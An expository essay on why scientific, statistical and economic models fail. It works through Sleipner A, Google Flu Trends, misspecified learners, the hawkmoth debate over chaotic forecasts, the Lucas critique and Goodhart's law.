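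Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz applied Duhem's point to computer models in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They took "verify" to mean establishing that a model is true, which is possible only in a closed system, like arithmetic, where the definitions settle everything that matters. Natural systems are open, so an unknown influence can always make a correct model's predictions fail or a wrong model's predictions succeed.

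In her later essay, Oreskes distinguishes three ways in which a model is open. Its makers may have omitted an important process, its equations may be poor approximations, or its parameters may not represent the right quantities. Adding detail does not close the model, because every new process raises the same questions. A more realistic model can therefore be harder to test, which she calls the complexity paradox. Calibration, the adjustment of parameters until the output matches observations, can also hide a mistaken concept. Ptolemaic astronomers put the Earth at the centre and added circles upon circles to match observations, and for decades their predictions were more accurate than those of the Copernican model.

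This argument succeeds against anyone who claims to have proved a model true, but it applies equally to every model of nature, including those that predict eclipses to the minute, so it can't help a user decide which models to rely on. Oreskes accepts that short-term predictions are valuable tests, because a failed prediction can reveal that something is wrong and because scientists can compare rival models against the same observations. She objects to long-range forecasts, which nobody can check in time. For example, the US Department of Energy forecast releases from the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain ten thousand years ahead.

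The openness of natural systems matters less to people who judge a model by whether it is adequate for a purpose. They need evidence only that it will serve that purpose under given conditions. A long record of forecasts can provide that evidence, but only for conditions like those in the record. In 1997 the US National Weather Service issued flood outlooks of 47.5 and 49 feet for Grand Forks, North Dakota. Residents prepared for 51 feet, but the river reached 54.11, higher than it had ever been, and caused one to two billion dollars of damage. Similarly, Leonard Konikow compared old groundwater models with what had happened since and found that they had typically failed because people had changed how they pumped and irrigated.

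### Verification and validation: the loss of Sleipner A

To engineers, verification means checking that a computer has solved the model's equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. Verifying a model in this sense doesn't require observing the real system.

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a platform for a North Sea gas field, sank in a Norwegian fjord as its builders lowered it into the water as part of a test. The crew heard a loud bang and the structure was under water within 18 minutes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), which reported the findings of the field's operator. The base consisted of 24 hollow cells, and the failure began at a tricell, the small triangular frame where three cells meet.

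The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and calculates approximate forces in each. Their global model had 23,000 pieces. In the area that failed, the calculated shear forces, which act across a wall and tend to slice it, were only 53% of the correct values. An account published with extracts from the report by SINTEF, the research organisation that advised the investigation, traces the error to an inaccurate approximate solution of the standard equations for an elastic solid. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the design would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which it had failed. The equations were therefore good enough to predict the failure, and the mistake was in verification, which is checking that the equations have been solved accurately.

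Detecting the mistake would also have taken little work. An engineer can repeat the calculation with smaller pieces, and if the answer changes much, the first was inaccurate. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, lists simple hand calculations among the other ways to obtain forces that balance the load. Its exercise based on the platform, *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)*, suggests that an experienced engineer can often predict where the critical sections will be. Statoil's investigators found that the designers had relied on the global analysis with few independent evaluations of its results.

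But correct forces would not have been enough. The investigators also found that the designers had detailed the steel reinforcement badly and had given the joint the same shear reinforcement as the neighbouring walls, although it needed a separate, detailed analysis. Even a perfect solution of the global model's equations would not have provided that analysis. The global model was the wrong model for the strength of the joint, which is a failure of validation.

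The two failures made each other worse. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall that broke had no stirrups, steel loops that resist shear, because the analysis had underestimated the forces. The tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or if certain steel bars had been half a metre longer. Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) recounts that the builder commissioned a full-scale trial of eight concrete test sections, which confirmed the causes the engineers had identified.

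### Looking for a pattern in the errors

Statisticians routinely check a model by plotting its residuals against the inputs, time and anything else that should not affect them. If the model is right, the residuals should look like noise. The line y = x − 1/6 is too low at both ends of the range and too high in the middle. When the measurement noise is 0.01, a dozen points are enough to show this curve in the residuals.

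Another check is to estimate the same parameter from different parts of the data. The school model gives values for g of roughly 9, 5 and 1.5 when it is fitted separately to the table-tennis ball's falls from 2, 20 and 100 metres. If the model were right, the three values would agree. Economists call a model over-identified when the data supply more conditions than the model has parameters to satisfy them, and they have formal tests for this kind of disagreement. But *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) reviewed recent American Economic Review articles that use a common method for such models and found little formal testing. The paper takes this as a sign that economists widely accept misspecification as normal. Economists who accept a misspecified model need to justify their choice of estimator, because different estimators applied to a wrong model estimate different quantities.

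Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern developed a Bayesian version of the same idea, the posterior predictive check, in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (1996). The researcher draws parameter values from the posterior, uses them to simulate data sets of the same size as the real one, and compares some feature of the simulated and real data. Suppose a hospital records its emergency admissions for 100 days and finds an average of 10 a day with a variance of 25. A researcher fits a Poisson model, which assumes that patients arrive independently at a constant rate and therefore makes the variance equal to the average. In nearly all the simulated data sets, the variance will lie between about 7 and 13. The real value of 25 is far outside this range, perhaps because admissions rise during epidemics.

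The check depends on which feature the researcher compares, because a match on a feature the model was fitted to reproduce is weak evidence for the model. If the researcher had compared averages, the simulations would have matched the data almost perfectly, because the fitting had already set the rate to reproduce the average.

### How much data does it take?

With enough data, nearly every model fails a statistical test. The statistician Joseph Berkson observed in 1938 that a standard test will reject a normal curve fitted to around 200,000 real observations of anything. A rejection may therefore depend more on the sample size than on the quality of the model.

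Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, measure how large a sample must be to reveal that a model is wrong. Their model credibility index is the sample size at which a chosen test, at a chosen significance level, would reject the model half the time. For a true model it is infinite. They estimated the index for a normal model of 1,239 women's blood pressures by drawing samples of various sizes from the data and testing each for normality. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and assumed distributions, strongly rejected normality on the full data. It rejected normality in only 13% of samples of 100 and in half of samples of 315, so the index is 315. Up to roughly that size, samples of these blood pressures are hard to distinguish from samples of a normal distribution.

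The index depends on the test, since each test is sensitive to different faults. Two other tests gave values of 220 and 240 for the same data. A test can also reject a model because of a trivial discrepancy. Lindsay and Liu found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject normality for the heights of 2,603 women, but did reject it after they rounded the heights to whole centimetres.

*Misspecification in Statistical Models* notes that the index is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the straight-line example shows how. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the divergence of the best line from the truth is only about 0.011. A standard test for curvature at the 5% level has a 50% chance of detecting the curve when the number of observations times the divergence is about 1.9, which here requires about 170 observations. With 50 observations,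 the test would miss the curve about four times in five.

A researcher in that position would have a model that passed its test but was wrong by more than 2 at x = 2. The index measures how hard a fault is to see in data like those already collected, whereas the harm depends on where someone uses the model. A fault with a high index may therefore cause ruinous errors, even though one with a low index may be harmless.

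### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began to estimate current levels of flu in the United States from its users' searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published figures based on doctor visits, but about two weeks late. Google's team compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that together matched best. The resulting estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures across nine regions, and 0.97 on later data that the team had held back.

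*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, explains what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. Google's team fitted the model to 1,152 data points, and many of the 50 million search terms they considered would match so few points by coincidence. They had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which rise in winter as flu does. Lazer and colleagues concluded that the model was partly detecting flu and partly detecting winter. Testing it on held-back data could not reveal this, because those data also came from an ordinary winter flu season.

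Google's model for estimating flu levels from searches missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring. Google then revised the model, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Checking the residuals would have exposed the problem early, because each week's error predicted the next week's well. Lazer and colleagues also found that projecting the CDC's late figures forward gave an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information. But Google had not compared its model with a simple alternative in a way that made the fault obvious, and it kept changing its search engine, which affected what people typed.

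### Models that produce their own evidence

These checks all need data that could count against the model. A learner whose own actions determine what data arrive may never collect any.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, prove that if such a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the learner's actions are the best ones given her beliefs, and those beliefs are the pseudo-true ones for the data her actions generate. The best-fitting belief therefore depends on what the learner does, just as the best straight line depended on where the researcher sampled.

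Cuimin Ba gives a simple example in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), a later version of which appeared in the American Economic Review in 2026 as *Robust Misspecified Models*. An artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 1.5 or 5. His average sales equal effort plus talent, multiplied by the demand for art. His true talent is 1 and the true demand is 2, so his best choice is an effort of 1, which earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. He has to infer the demand from his sales.

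Suppose he is certain that his talent is 2. With an effort of 1 he expects sales of three times the demand, so when he sells 4 he concludes that demand is only 1.33. At that level of demand effort is not worthwhile, so he stops trying. He now sells 2, which he attributes to a talent of 2 multiplied by a demand of 1. This confirms his belief that effort is pointless, and he goes on earning 2 instead of 2.5. His model is wrong only about what would happen if he worked harder. Its forecast of his sales is exactly right on average, so no analysis of his sales records will reveal the fault.

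An artist who is certain that his talent is 0 makes the opposite mistake but cannot settle on a level of effort. When his effort is 1, his sales are 4, so he infers that demand is 4, which makes an effort of 2 worthwhile. His sales are then 6, so he infers that demand is 3, at which an effort of 1 is better. He keeps switching between the two efforts, and no single level of demand fits all his sales.

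Ba supposes that the artist will switch to another model if it makes the data more probable than his own model does by some factor, say ten. The underconfident artist will eventually switch to the correct model however large the factor is, because the evidence against his own keeps growing. The overconfident artist may never switch. Suppose he initially gave a 20% probability to the self-confirming belief that demand is 1. As long as he makes no effort, that part of his model predicts his sales as well as the truth does. The correct model can therefore never make the data more than five times as probable as his own model does, which is less than the factor of ten he needs to switch. In general, he has some chance of keeping the wrong model forever if his initial probability for the self-confirming belief is more than one divided by the factor.

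*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper, applies the result to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and do not learn that they are wrong, whereas extreme optimists trade and gradually find out. The exact conditions depend on the rule for comparing models. In her *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025), Ba considers a learner who compares models only at their best-fitting parameter values. Any model, even the correct one, can then lose to some rival, because a rival with enough free parameters can always fit the noise better.

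In some Berk–Nash equilibria, the wrong model is easier to detect. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones, although neither affects how the student does next time. More ordinary performances tend to follow unusually good or bad ones, so praise seems to do harm and criticism seems to work, and the instructor becomes too critical. Her model assumes that each student's next performance will equal the last one plus a constant, with one constant for praise and another for criticism. If she plotted her prediction errors against the first performance, she would see a clear slope.

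The model may also be wrong in a way that does not affect the choice. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker believes that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate, when the rate rises with income. If the random part of income is normally distributed, the single rate that fits best is the average of the true marginal rates at the worker's chosen effort. That average is all the worker needs to choose the right effort.

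The overconfident artist could expose his mistake by occasionally making an effort of 1. He would expect sales of 3 and get 4. But if he does not question his talent, he will only raise his estimate of demand a little, as he did before he gave up. To find the mistake, he has to record his sales at both levels of effort and compare his model with one that allows his talent to differ from 2. A talent of 1 and a demand of 2 fit both sales figures exactly.

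## Small structural errors in chaotic systems

The overconfident artist's model was seriously wrong but forecast his sales exactly. A model can also be almost right about each step of a process and still give useless forecasts of where the process will be eight steps later. The danger is greatest in chaotic systems, which magnify small differences. In Box's terms, the answer becomes more sensitive to a departure from the truth with every step the forecaster looks ahead.

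### Why forecasters run a model many times

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this sensitivity when he repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather. According to *Bounded Responsibility and Bounded Ethics of Science and Technology*, he restarted the simulation partway through by typing in numbers from a printout. The computer had worked to six decimal places but the printout showed only three, so a number like 0.506127 became 0.506. The second run differed significantly from the first. In 1972 Lorenz asked in the title of a talk whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, and sensitivity to initial conditions has been known as the butterfly effect ever since.

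A one-line equation can behave in the same way. Let x be the number of fish in a pond as a fraction of the most it can hold, and suppose that next week's value is 4x(1 − x), an equation called the logistic map. A small population nearly quadruples in a week, and a crowded one crashes. Starting at 0.300 gives 0.448 after eight weeks, but starting at 0.301 gives 0.719. In the long run, the map doubles a small difference about once a week, so an error of 0.001 typically grows to about 0.25 in eight weeks. Counting the fish ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about three weeks.

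Forecasters deal with uncertainty about a system's starting point by running the model from many starting points, chosen to reflect that uncertainty. The collection of runs is called an ensemble, and the share of runs with a given outcome serves as the forecast probability of that outcome. This works when the equations are right and the starting points represent the uncertainty correctly, because the forecaster then knows exactly where each starting point leads. As the runs spread out, the forecast becomes vaguer and eventually no better than the long-run frequencies, but it is not misleading.

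### Laplace's demon and his apprentices

*Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens to such forecasts when the equations are slightly wrong. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the exact state of everything, and could calculate the whole future. The paper gives this demon two apprentices, who can also calculate anything but cannot measure the starting state exactly. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation, but the Freshman has only an approximation.

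The Freshman forecasts the fish with the logistic map. The true equation is a quartic map, which adds a small term whose size depends on a number ε. Frigg and colleagues set ε to 0.1. If y stands for the Freshman's forecast for next week, 4x(1 − x), the true value is then y − 0.02y(1 − y). The two differ most when y is 0.5, and then by only 0.005. (The equation in the accepted version of the paper has a wrong sign. With the sign corrected, it gives this figure.)

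The Freshman trusts his model because he assumes that if a model's equation is close to the true one, the model's probabilities will stay close to the true probabilities at all later times. Frigg and colleagues call this assumption the closeness-to-goodness link. The table gives a first indication that it is false.

| Week | Logistic map from 0.300 | Logistic map from 0.301 | Quartic map from 0.300 |
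|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.347 |

The first and last columns start from exactly the same state, so a perfect count of the fish would not have helped the Freshman.

Frigg and colleagues compared probability forecasts by running 1,024 closely spaced starting points through both equations and counting how many ended in each of 32 equal bins between 0 and 1. After two and four weeks, the two distributions overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the true state lay among the Senior Apprentice's points, in a range to which the Freshman had given almost no probability.

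Frigg and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions and measured the mismatch at week eight by relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). The apprentices agreed in only about a quarter of the cases. In almost half, the divergence was 7 or more, so the Freshman typically gave the actual outcome less than a thousandth of the probability the Senior Apprentice gave it.

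The ordinary butterfly effect is enough to explain this. Suppose that every step doubles the existing errors and the model adds a new error of size d. If the new errors all have the same sign, they add up to d(2ⁿ − 1) after n steps, almost as much as the d × 2ⁿ that an error of d in the starting point would produce. In the pond, the Freshman's equation is off by about 0.0025 in an average week. His starting points lie close together, so its error is nearly the same for all of them at first, and the whole ensemble drifts away from the truth. The ensemble's width reflects only his uncertainty about the count, so it doesn't reveal the drift. If his count had been much less accurate, the ensemble would have been wide enough to include the truth.

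A single counterexample refutes the closeness-to-goodness link as a general rule, and the 2,048 repetitions show that this one does not depend on an unlucky starting point. Every repetition used the same pair of equations, however, so the experiment shows that a small structural error can ruin a probability forecast, but not how often or how soon small errors in other models do so.

### The Pond Casino

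The distributions still look similar at four weeks, so the Freshman opens a casino where people bet on which bin the fish population will be in four weeks later. He sets the odds from his model's probabilities. If he gives a bin a 10% chance, a winning bet on it returns ten times the stake.

Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and had no information that the casino lacked. In every round, each bet a tenth of his current wealth on bins whose model probability lay in a fixed range. The first bet on bins with a probability above 50%, the second on those between 25% and 50%, and so on down to the last, who bet on those below 1 in 256. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their original money and the other two had gone broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and ran it from 2,048 different starting distributions. Most of the casinos failed within a few rounds,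 and the last failed after 40.

Small errors in the probabilities of unlikely events can be this expensive because the odds on those events are long. A bet on a bin with a model probability of 1% pays 100 times the stake, so if the bin actually comes up 3% of the time, a gambler gets back £3 on average for every £1 staked.

The Freshman can stay in business by offering shorter odds. When he never paid more than five times the stake, as though every event had at least a 20% chance, no gambler beat him. With a minimum of 10%, one still did, and with 5%, two did. The numbers behind these odds are no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 100%. If the model gives an event a 95% chance, that figure stays the same while the figure for its opposite rises from 5% to 20%, for a total of 115%. Frigg and colleagues think that people who know their model is wrong should hold beliefs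 of this kind, but leave open how to make decisions with them.

The casino is more exposed than most forecasters because the Freshman never learns from his losses. A real bookmaker would record which bins came up and change the odds. Frigg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that when a system keeps returning to similar states, it may be possible to tell good forecasts from bad ones. The example is therefore most relevant to people who must commit before any such record exists, such as an insurer pricing a risk decades ahead.

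### Structural stability and the hawkmoth effect

Frigg and colleagues use mathematical results about structural stability to show that the pond is not an unusual case. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the pattern of its trajectories essentially the same. Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontrjagin defined the idea in 1937 for systems with two variables. They required that moving each point only a tiny distance be enough to turn the old trajectories into the new ones.

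The modern definition does not limit the distance. Let f be the rule that takes the original system forward one step and g the rule for the changed system. The two systems are equivalent if there is a continuous, reversible transformation h such that applying f and then h always gives the same result as applying h and then g. Stretching a rubber sheet marked with the trajectories of one system, without tearing it, would then produce the trajectories of the other.

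In 1962 Maurício Peixoto showed that every continuous-time system on a two-dimensional surface has structurally stable systems arbitrarily close to it. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this fails in higher dimensions, where some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues concluded that we should assume by default that nonlinear models are not structurally stable, and that anyone who wants to predict with a particular model has to argue that it is. They described their step from unstable trajectories to diverging probabilities as plausible but not proven.

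Erica Thompson coined the term "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect, in her 2013 doctoral thesis. She defined it as structural instability, but Frigg and colleagues also use the term for the way a small structural error made the Freshman's forecasts useless. Much of the dispute is about whether structural instability leads to this kind of forecast failure.

### The case against the hawkmoth effect

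Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018) argue in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that a lack of structural stability does not by itself make prediction fail. In a chaotic system, trajectories from almost all nearby starting points move apart exponentially. The absence of structural stability is a much weaker condition. It requires only that every neighbourhood of the model, however small, contain at least one other model whose trajectories cannot be continuously deformed into the original ones. The forecasts of that other model might differ negligibly from the original's. Nabergall and colleagues give the solar system as an example of a structurally unstable system that astronomers nonetheless predict very well.

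Structural stability would not have made the Freshman's forecasts reliable either. Suppose the true rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part, and the model does the same but also adds 0.001 at each step. The two are equivalent in the rubber-sheet sense, because the model's trajectories are the true ones shifted down by 0.001 (numbers just below 1 count as neighbours of 0). Yet a true trajectory and a model trajectory that start from the same point are 0.255 apart after eight steps. A forecaster who started the model 0.001 too low would stay within 0.001 of the truth forever, but the Freshman has no reason to do that. Structural stability therefore guarantees that some trajectory of the model follows the true one, but not that this trajectory begins at the true starting point.

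Nabergall and colleagues also object to any suggestion that the problem affects almost all nonlinear models. To say what share of models has some property, we need a way to measure the size of a set of models, and the space of all possible equations has no natural measure. Smale's theorem does not provide one, because it concerns which systems lie near which others, and nearness does not determine share. Fractions, for instance, lie arbitrarily close to every number on the number line but make up a vanishingly small share of it. Frigg and colleagues themselves argue that the Freshman cannot assign probabilities to all possible models and average their forecasts, because spaces of functions do not come with a measure. By that argument, they cannot say that most models are like the Freshman's.

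The critics then challenge the pond example itself with two theorems. They first prove that you can take any model with bounded outputs, mix in a small enough amount of any other bounded function, and keep the largest one-step difference as small as you like. Two models that are close by this measure may therefore behave completely differently later, so it is unsurprising that someone could find one that diverges from the logistic map. They also prove that infinitely many polynomials with large coefficients stay close to zero everywhere between 0 and 1. A large change to an equation can therefore look small if x cannot leave that range. Nabergall and colleagues illustrate this by plotting the difference between the two pond equations from −2 to 3, where it becomes enormous.

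The second theorem barely weakens the example, because the fish population cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. The first shows that a small one-step error is weak evidence that two models are alike, but the Freshman's equation is also close to the truth by a stricter standard, because the slopes of the two curves never differ by more than 2%. The divergence doesn't depend on a peculiar choice of extra term either. Unless the errors happened to cancel, almost any error of about 0.0025 a week would noticeably displace a trajectory within eight or nine weeks, because each week's error keeps doubling. So the example is more typical of chaotic models than the critics allow, at least for a forecaster who wants to know the state at a particular time and has measured the starting point very accurately.

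Nabergall and colleagues are right, though, that the pond does not illustrate the theorems about structural stability. Those theorems apply only to maps that can be run backwards. The logistic map cannot be run backwards, because 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. If we drop that requirement, even a rule that gives the same output for every input counts as structurally unstable. They mention another definition, by Robert Devaney, that covers maps of this kind, but many versions of the logistic map are structurally stable under it.

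### Hurricane Sandy and the weather record

Weather forecasting is a good test of both positions because the atmosphere is chaotic, all weather models have structural errors, and forecasters soon learn whether their predictions were right.

Nabergall and colleagues describe two ensemble forecasts of Hurricane Sandy made seven to ten days before it reached the United States in October 2012. The ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts accurately predicted that the storm would strike the New York area, while the ensemble from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction predicted that it would head out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that the differences in the models' structure mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions.

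The comparison does not quite isolate the effect of model structure, because each centre also makes its own estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Separating the two causes would require running both models from the same starting state. Still, an ensemble that varies only the starting points cannot represent errors in the equations, and the American forecast shows how serious that omission can be. The case supports the claim that structural errors can ruin a forecast. It also counts against the claim that they always do, because the European model was structurally wrong too and gave a very good forecast.

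The long-term record of weather forecasting is harder for Frigg and colleagues to explain. According to Nabergall and colleagues, meteorologists generally accept that most of the error growth in weather forecasts comes from the models. Forecasts have improved quickly, partly because of better observations but largely because the models represent physical processes better. If "only the slightest" structural error made a model's predictions unfit for decisions, as Frigg and colleagues wrote in 2014, it is hard to see why reducing the errors in models that were still wrong would help so much.

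A weaker version of the closeness-to-goodness link holds for both the pond and the weather. A model that is close to the truth forecasts well for a limited time, and a closer model does so for longer. If errors double at every step, halving the structural error extends good forecasts by one step, and making it a thousand times smaller extends them by about ten.

Leaving out a process can be more serious than a small error in one the model includes. Nabergall and colleagues give the example of the ozone hole, which was produced by chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds when chlorofluorocarbons were present. A model without those reactions would never have shown a hole from any starting conditions. Viscosity has almost no direct effect on most of the air around an aeroplane, but equations that omit it cannot explain how the wings set up the circulation that keeps the plane in the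 air.

### What is still in dispute

Both sides have moved away from their strongest claims. *An antidote for hawkmoths* (2017), an earlier draft by the same three critics, denied that anything like a hawkmoth effect threatened even weather forecasts. The 2018 version accepts that structural error sometimes ruins a forecast faster than chaos does, and says that only evidence about the particular model and decision can show when this happens.

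Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error places limits in principle on the model's ability to give probabilities that people can act on. This is narrower than the 2014 claim, which covered any nonlinear model with the slightest error. The critics reject the narrower claim too, because they hold that an unstable model with a small error may forecast almost perfectly for as long as anyone needs.

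In an independent assessment, *Climate modelling and structural stability*, Lam (2021) finds that both sides agree structural error is a real worry in some cases. They differ mainly over how widely it applies and how structural stability relates to it. Lam partly agrees with each side on the mathematics. Smale's theorem does not prevent whole classes of climate models from being structurally stable, but a model that lacks structural stability may settle into a qualitatively different pattern of behaviour from the real climate. This can make its projections unreliable even if nobody can say how fast the error grows.

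The argument matters most for climate projections, which nobody can check in time. The 2017 draft cites an argument by Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin that these projections are not meant to depend on the starting state at all, because they describe changes in long-run averages rather than the weather on a given day. The pond example gives this some support. By weeks 16 and 32, the apprentices' distributions had begun to look alike again because both were approaching the long-run frequencies of their equations. Frigg and colleagues warn that similar equations need not have similar long-run frequencies, and that a changing climate has no fixed frequencies to approach.

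They aim their warning at very detailed projections, such as the UK Climate Projections of 2009 (UKCP09), which included forecasts of the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. They say the warning casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which is supported by basic physics and observation. The 2017 draft argues in response that an argument against nonlinear models in general must apply to more than the detailed projections. To attribute the observed warming to human activity, scientists have to use models to estimate what would have happened without it. This objection is fair against the broadest statements of the hawkmoth effect. It has less force against the example, where the fine detail at week eight was wrong but the broad distribution later on was roughly right.

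Lam would judge each projection by whether it stays much the same under small changes to the model's structure, rather than require the model itself to be structurally stable, which might rule out most climate models. In the pond example, changing the equation slightly moves the forecast for week eight to different bins, so the Freshman should not rely on it, but the forecast for week 32 changes much less. He could discover this without knowing the true equation, by altering the parts of his own that he trusts least and running it again. Modellers do something similar when they compare several independently built models. The test reveals sensitivity only to changes that somebody thinks of trying, and before the discovery of the ozone hole, a modeller might not have thought of adding reactions on polar clouds.

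## Systems that respond to forecasts and policies

People respond to forecasts and to the policies based on them, whereas the weather is unaffected by a forecast of rain. A relation found in past data about people may therefore hold only as long as nobody uses it. For example, if a bank with guards has never been robbed, its records don't show that it could do without the guards, because the records come from a time when robbers knew the guards were there.

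### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the large statistical models that economists then used to compare government policies. Such a model calculated the next state of the economy from its present state, the policy, some random shocks and a set of fixed parameters. Economists estimated the parameters from past data and then simulated each policy. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes the parameters, so even a perfect estimate of the old ones would give wrong predictions.

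His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Lucas wrote it in terms of output, but the argument is the same for unemployment. Suppose that, in percentages,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment, because firms that see their own prices rise mistake part of the general increase for stronger demand for their products. Suppose also that inflation has varied around 2% for decades and that everyone expects 2%. An economist who plots the data will find that unemployment equals 6 − 0.5 × inflation. This stable relation suggests that the government can lower unemployment to 3% by raising inflation to 6%.

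| Stage | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Policy begins | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| People come to expect it | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Government gives up | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The policy lowers unemployment only until people expect the inflation it causes. After that, the country has 6% inflation and the same unemployment as before, and an economist who refits the Phillips curve will find that it has shifted upwards. Lucas observed that the models of his day had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the shift that followed.

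Economists had used their models to test whether lasting inflation lowers unemployment, and the models always implied that it did. Lucas showed that such a test can find a trade-off where none exists. Suppose output rises only when inflation is higher than people expect, and people know that half of any unusual inflation normally carries over to the next year. Output then depends on this year's inflation minus half of last year's. To simulate a permanent one-point rise, the economist adds the two effects, 1 and −0.5, and concludes that half the benefit will last. But people subtract only half of last year's inflation because only half of it persisted under the old policy. If the rise were permanent, they would learn to subtract all of it, and the gain in output would disappear.

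The steepness of the curve also depends on policy. In Lucas's model, sellers cannot tell whether an unexpected price reflects demand for their own product or a change in all prices. If these two sources vary equally, sellers attribute half of any surprise to demand for their own product. If an erratic policy quadruples the variance of the general price level, they attribute only a fifth of the surprise to that demand, and output responds much less to the same surprise.

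Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated how a tax credit affects business investment, assuming that firms treat every change in the credit as permanent. A temporary credit has a stronger effect because firms hurry to use it. If a credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. Lucas expected a smaller ratio if firms adjusted more slowly.

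The models still forecast well a few months ahead. Forecasters continually adjusted them to correct for recent errors, so the forecasts could follow slow changes in the parameters. Lucas concluded that forecasting success was no evidence that the same models could be used to compare policies.

### Do models of preferences and technology escape?

The usual response to Lucas is to model what people want and what they can produce, then work out their decisions again for each policy. In his example, sellers' willingness to work more when their relative price rises should be reasonably stable because it reflects tastes and technology, but their guesses about inflation should change with policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an early attempt to repair existing models in this way, by letting expectations adjust to each policy in simulations of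 different rates of money growth.

This works only if the remaining parameters are stable and people form expectations as the model assumes. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's own strategy is open to his critique. People as well informed as the theory assumes would already have allowed for the chance that the policy rule would change, rather than treating today's rule as permanent and being surprised by a new one.

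The evidence on parameter stability is mixed. In 2007 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez estimated a modern model of this type on US data while allowing its supposedly fixed parameters to drift. The parameters describing how firms set prices drifted along with inflation. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models with forward-looking expectations were less stable across changes in US monetary policy than older models without such expectations. Keynesian economists also tested for the shifts that Lucas described, and argued that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had mostly other causes. Economists therefore cannot assume that a parameter will stay constant when policy changes just because a theory classes it as a preference or a technology. The Lucas critique is a good reason to test for instability, but it does not show how large it will be.

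### Targets, bank runs and election polls

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. Goodhart's law, as now usually understood, is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Suppose short waits in emergency departments have been a sign of good hospitals, and a health ministry orders every hospital to see patients within four hours of arrival. A hospital can reduce its recorded waits without improving care by leaving patients in ambulances outside, which delays the start of the clock.

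In the Phillips curve example, by contrast, the government really does raise inflation, and the statistics record it correctly. The expected fall in unemployment fails to last because people's expectations change. In the hospital example, the recorded wait itself no longer represents what it used to. (A target can also fail without any gaming, when someone searches for the option with the best score and finds one that the measure overrates.)

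A forecast can also change the outcome without any policy or target. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the study of this effect to Oskar Morgenstern in 1928, with later work by Robert Merton in 1948 and by Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in 1954. Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. A warning of heavy traffic can be self-defeating if enough drivers stay at home.

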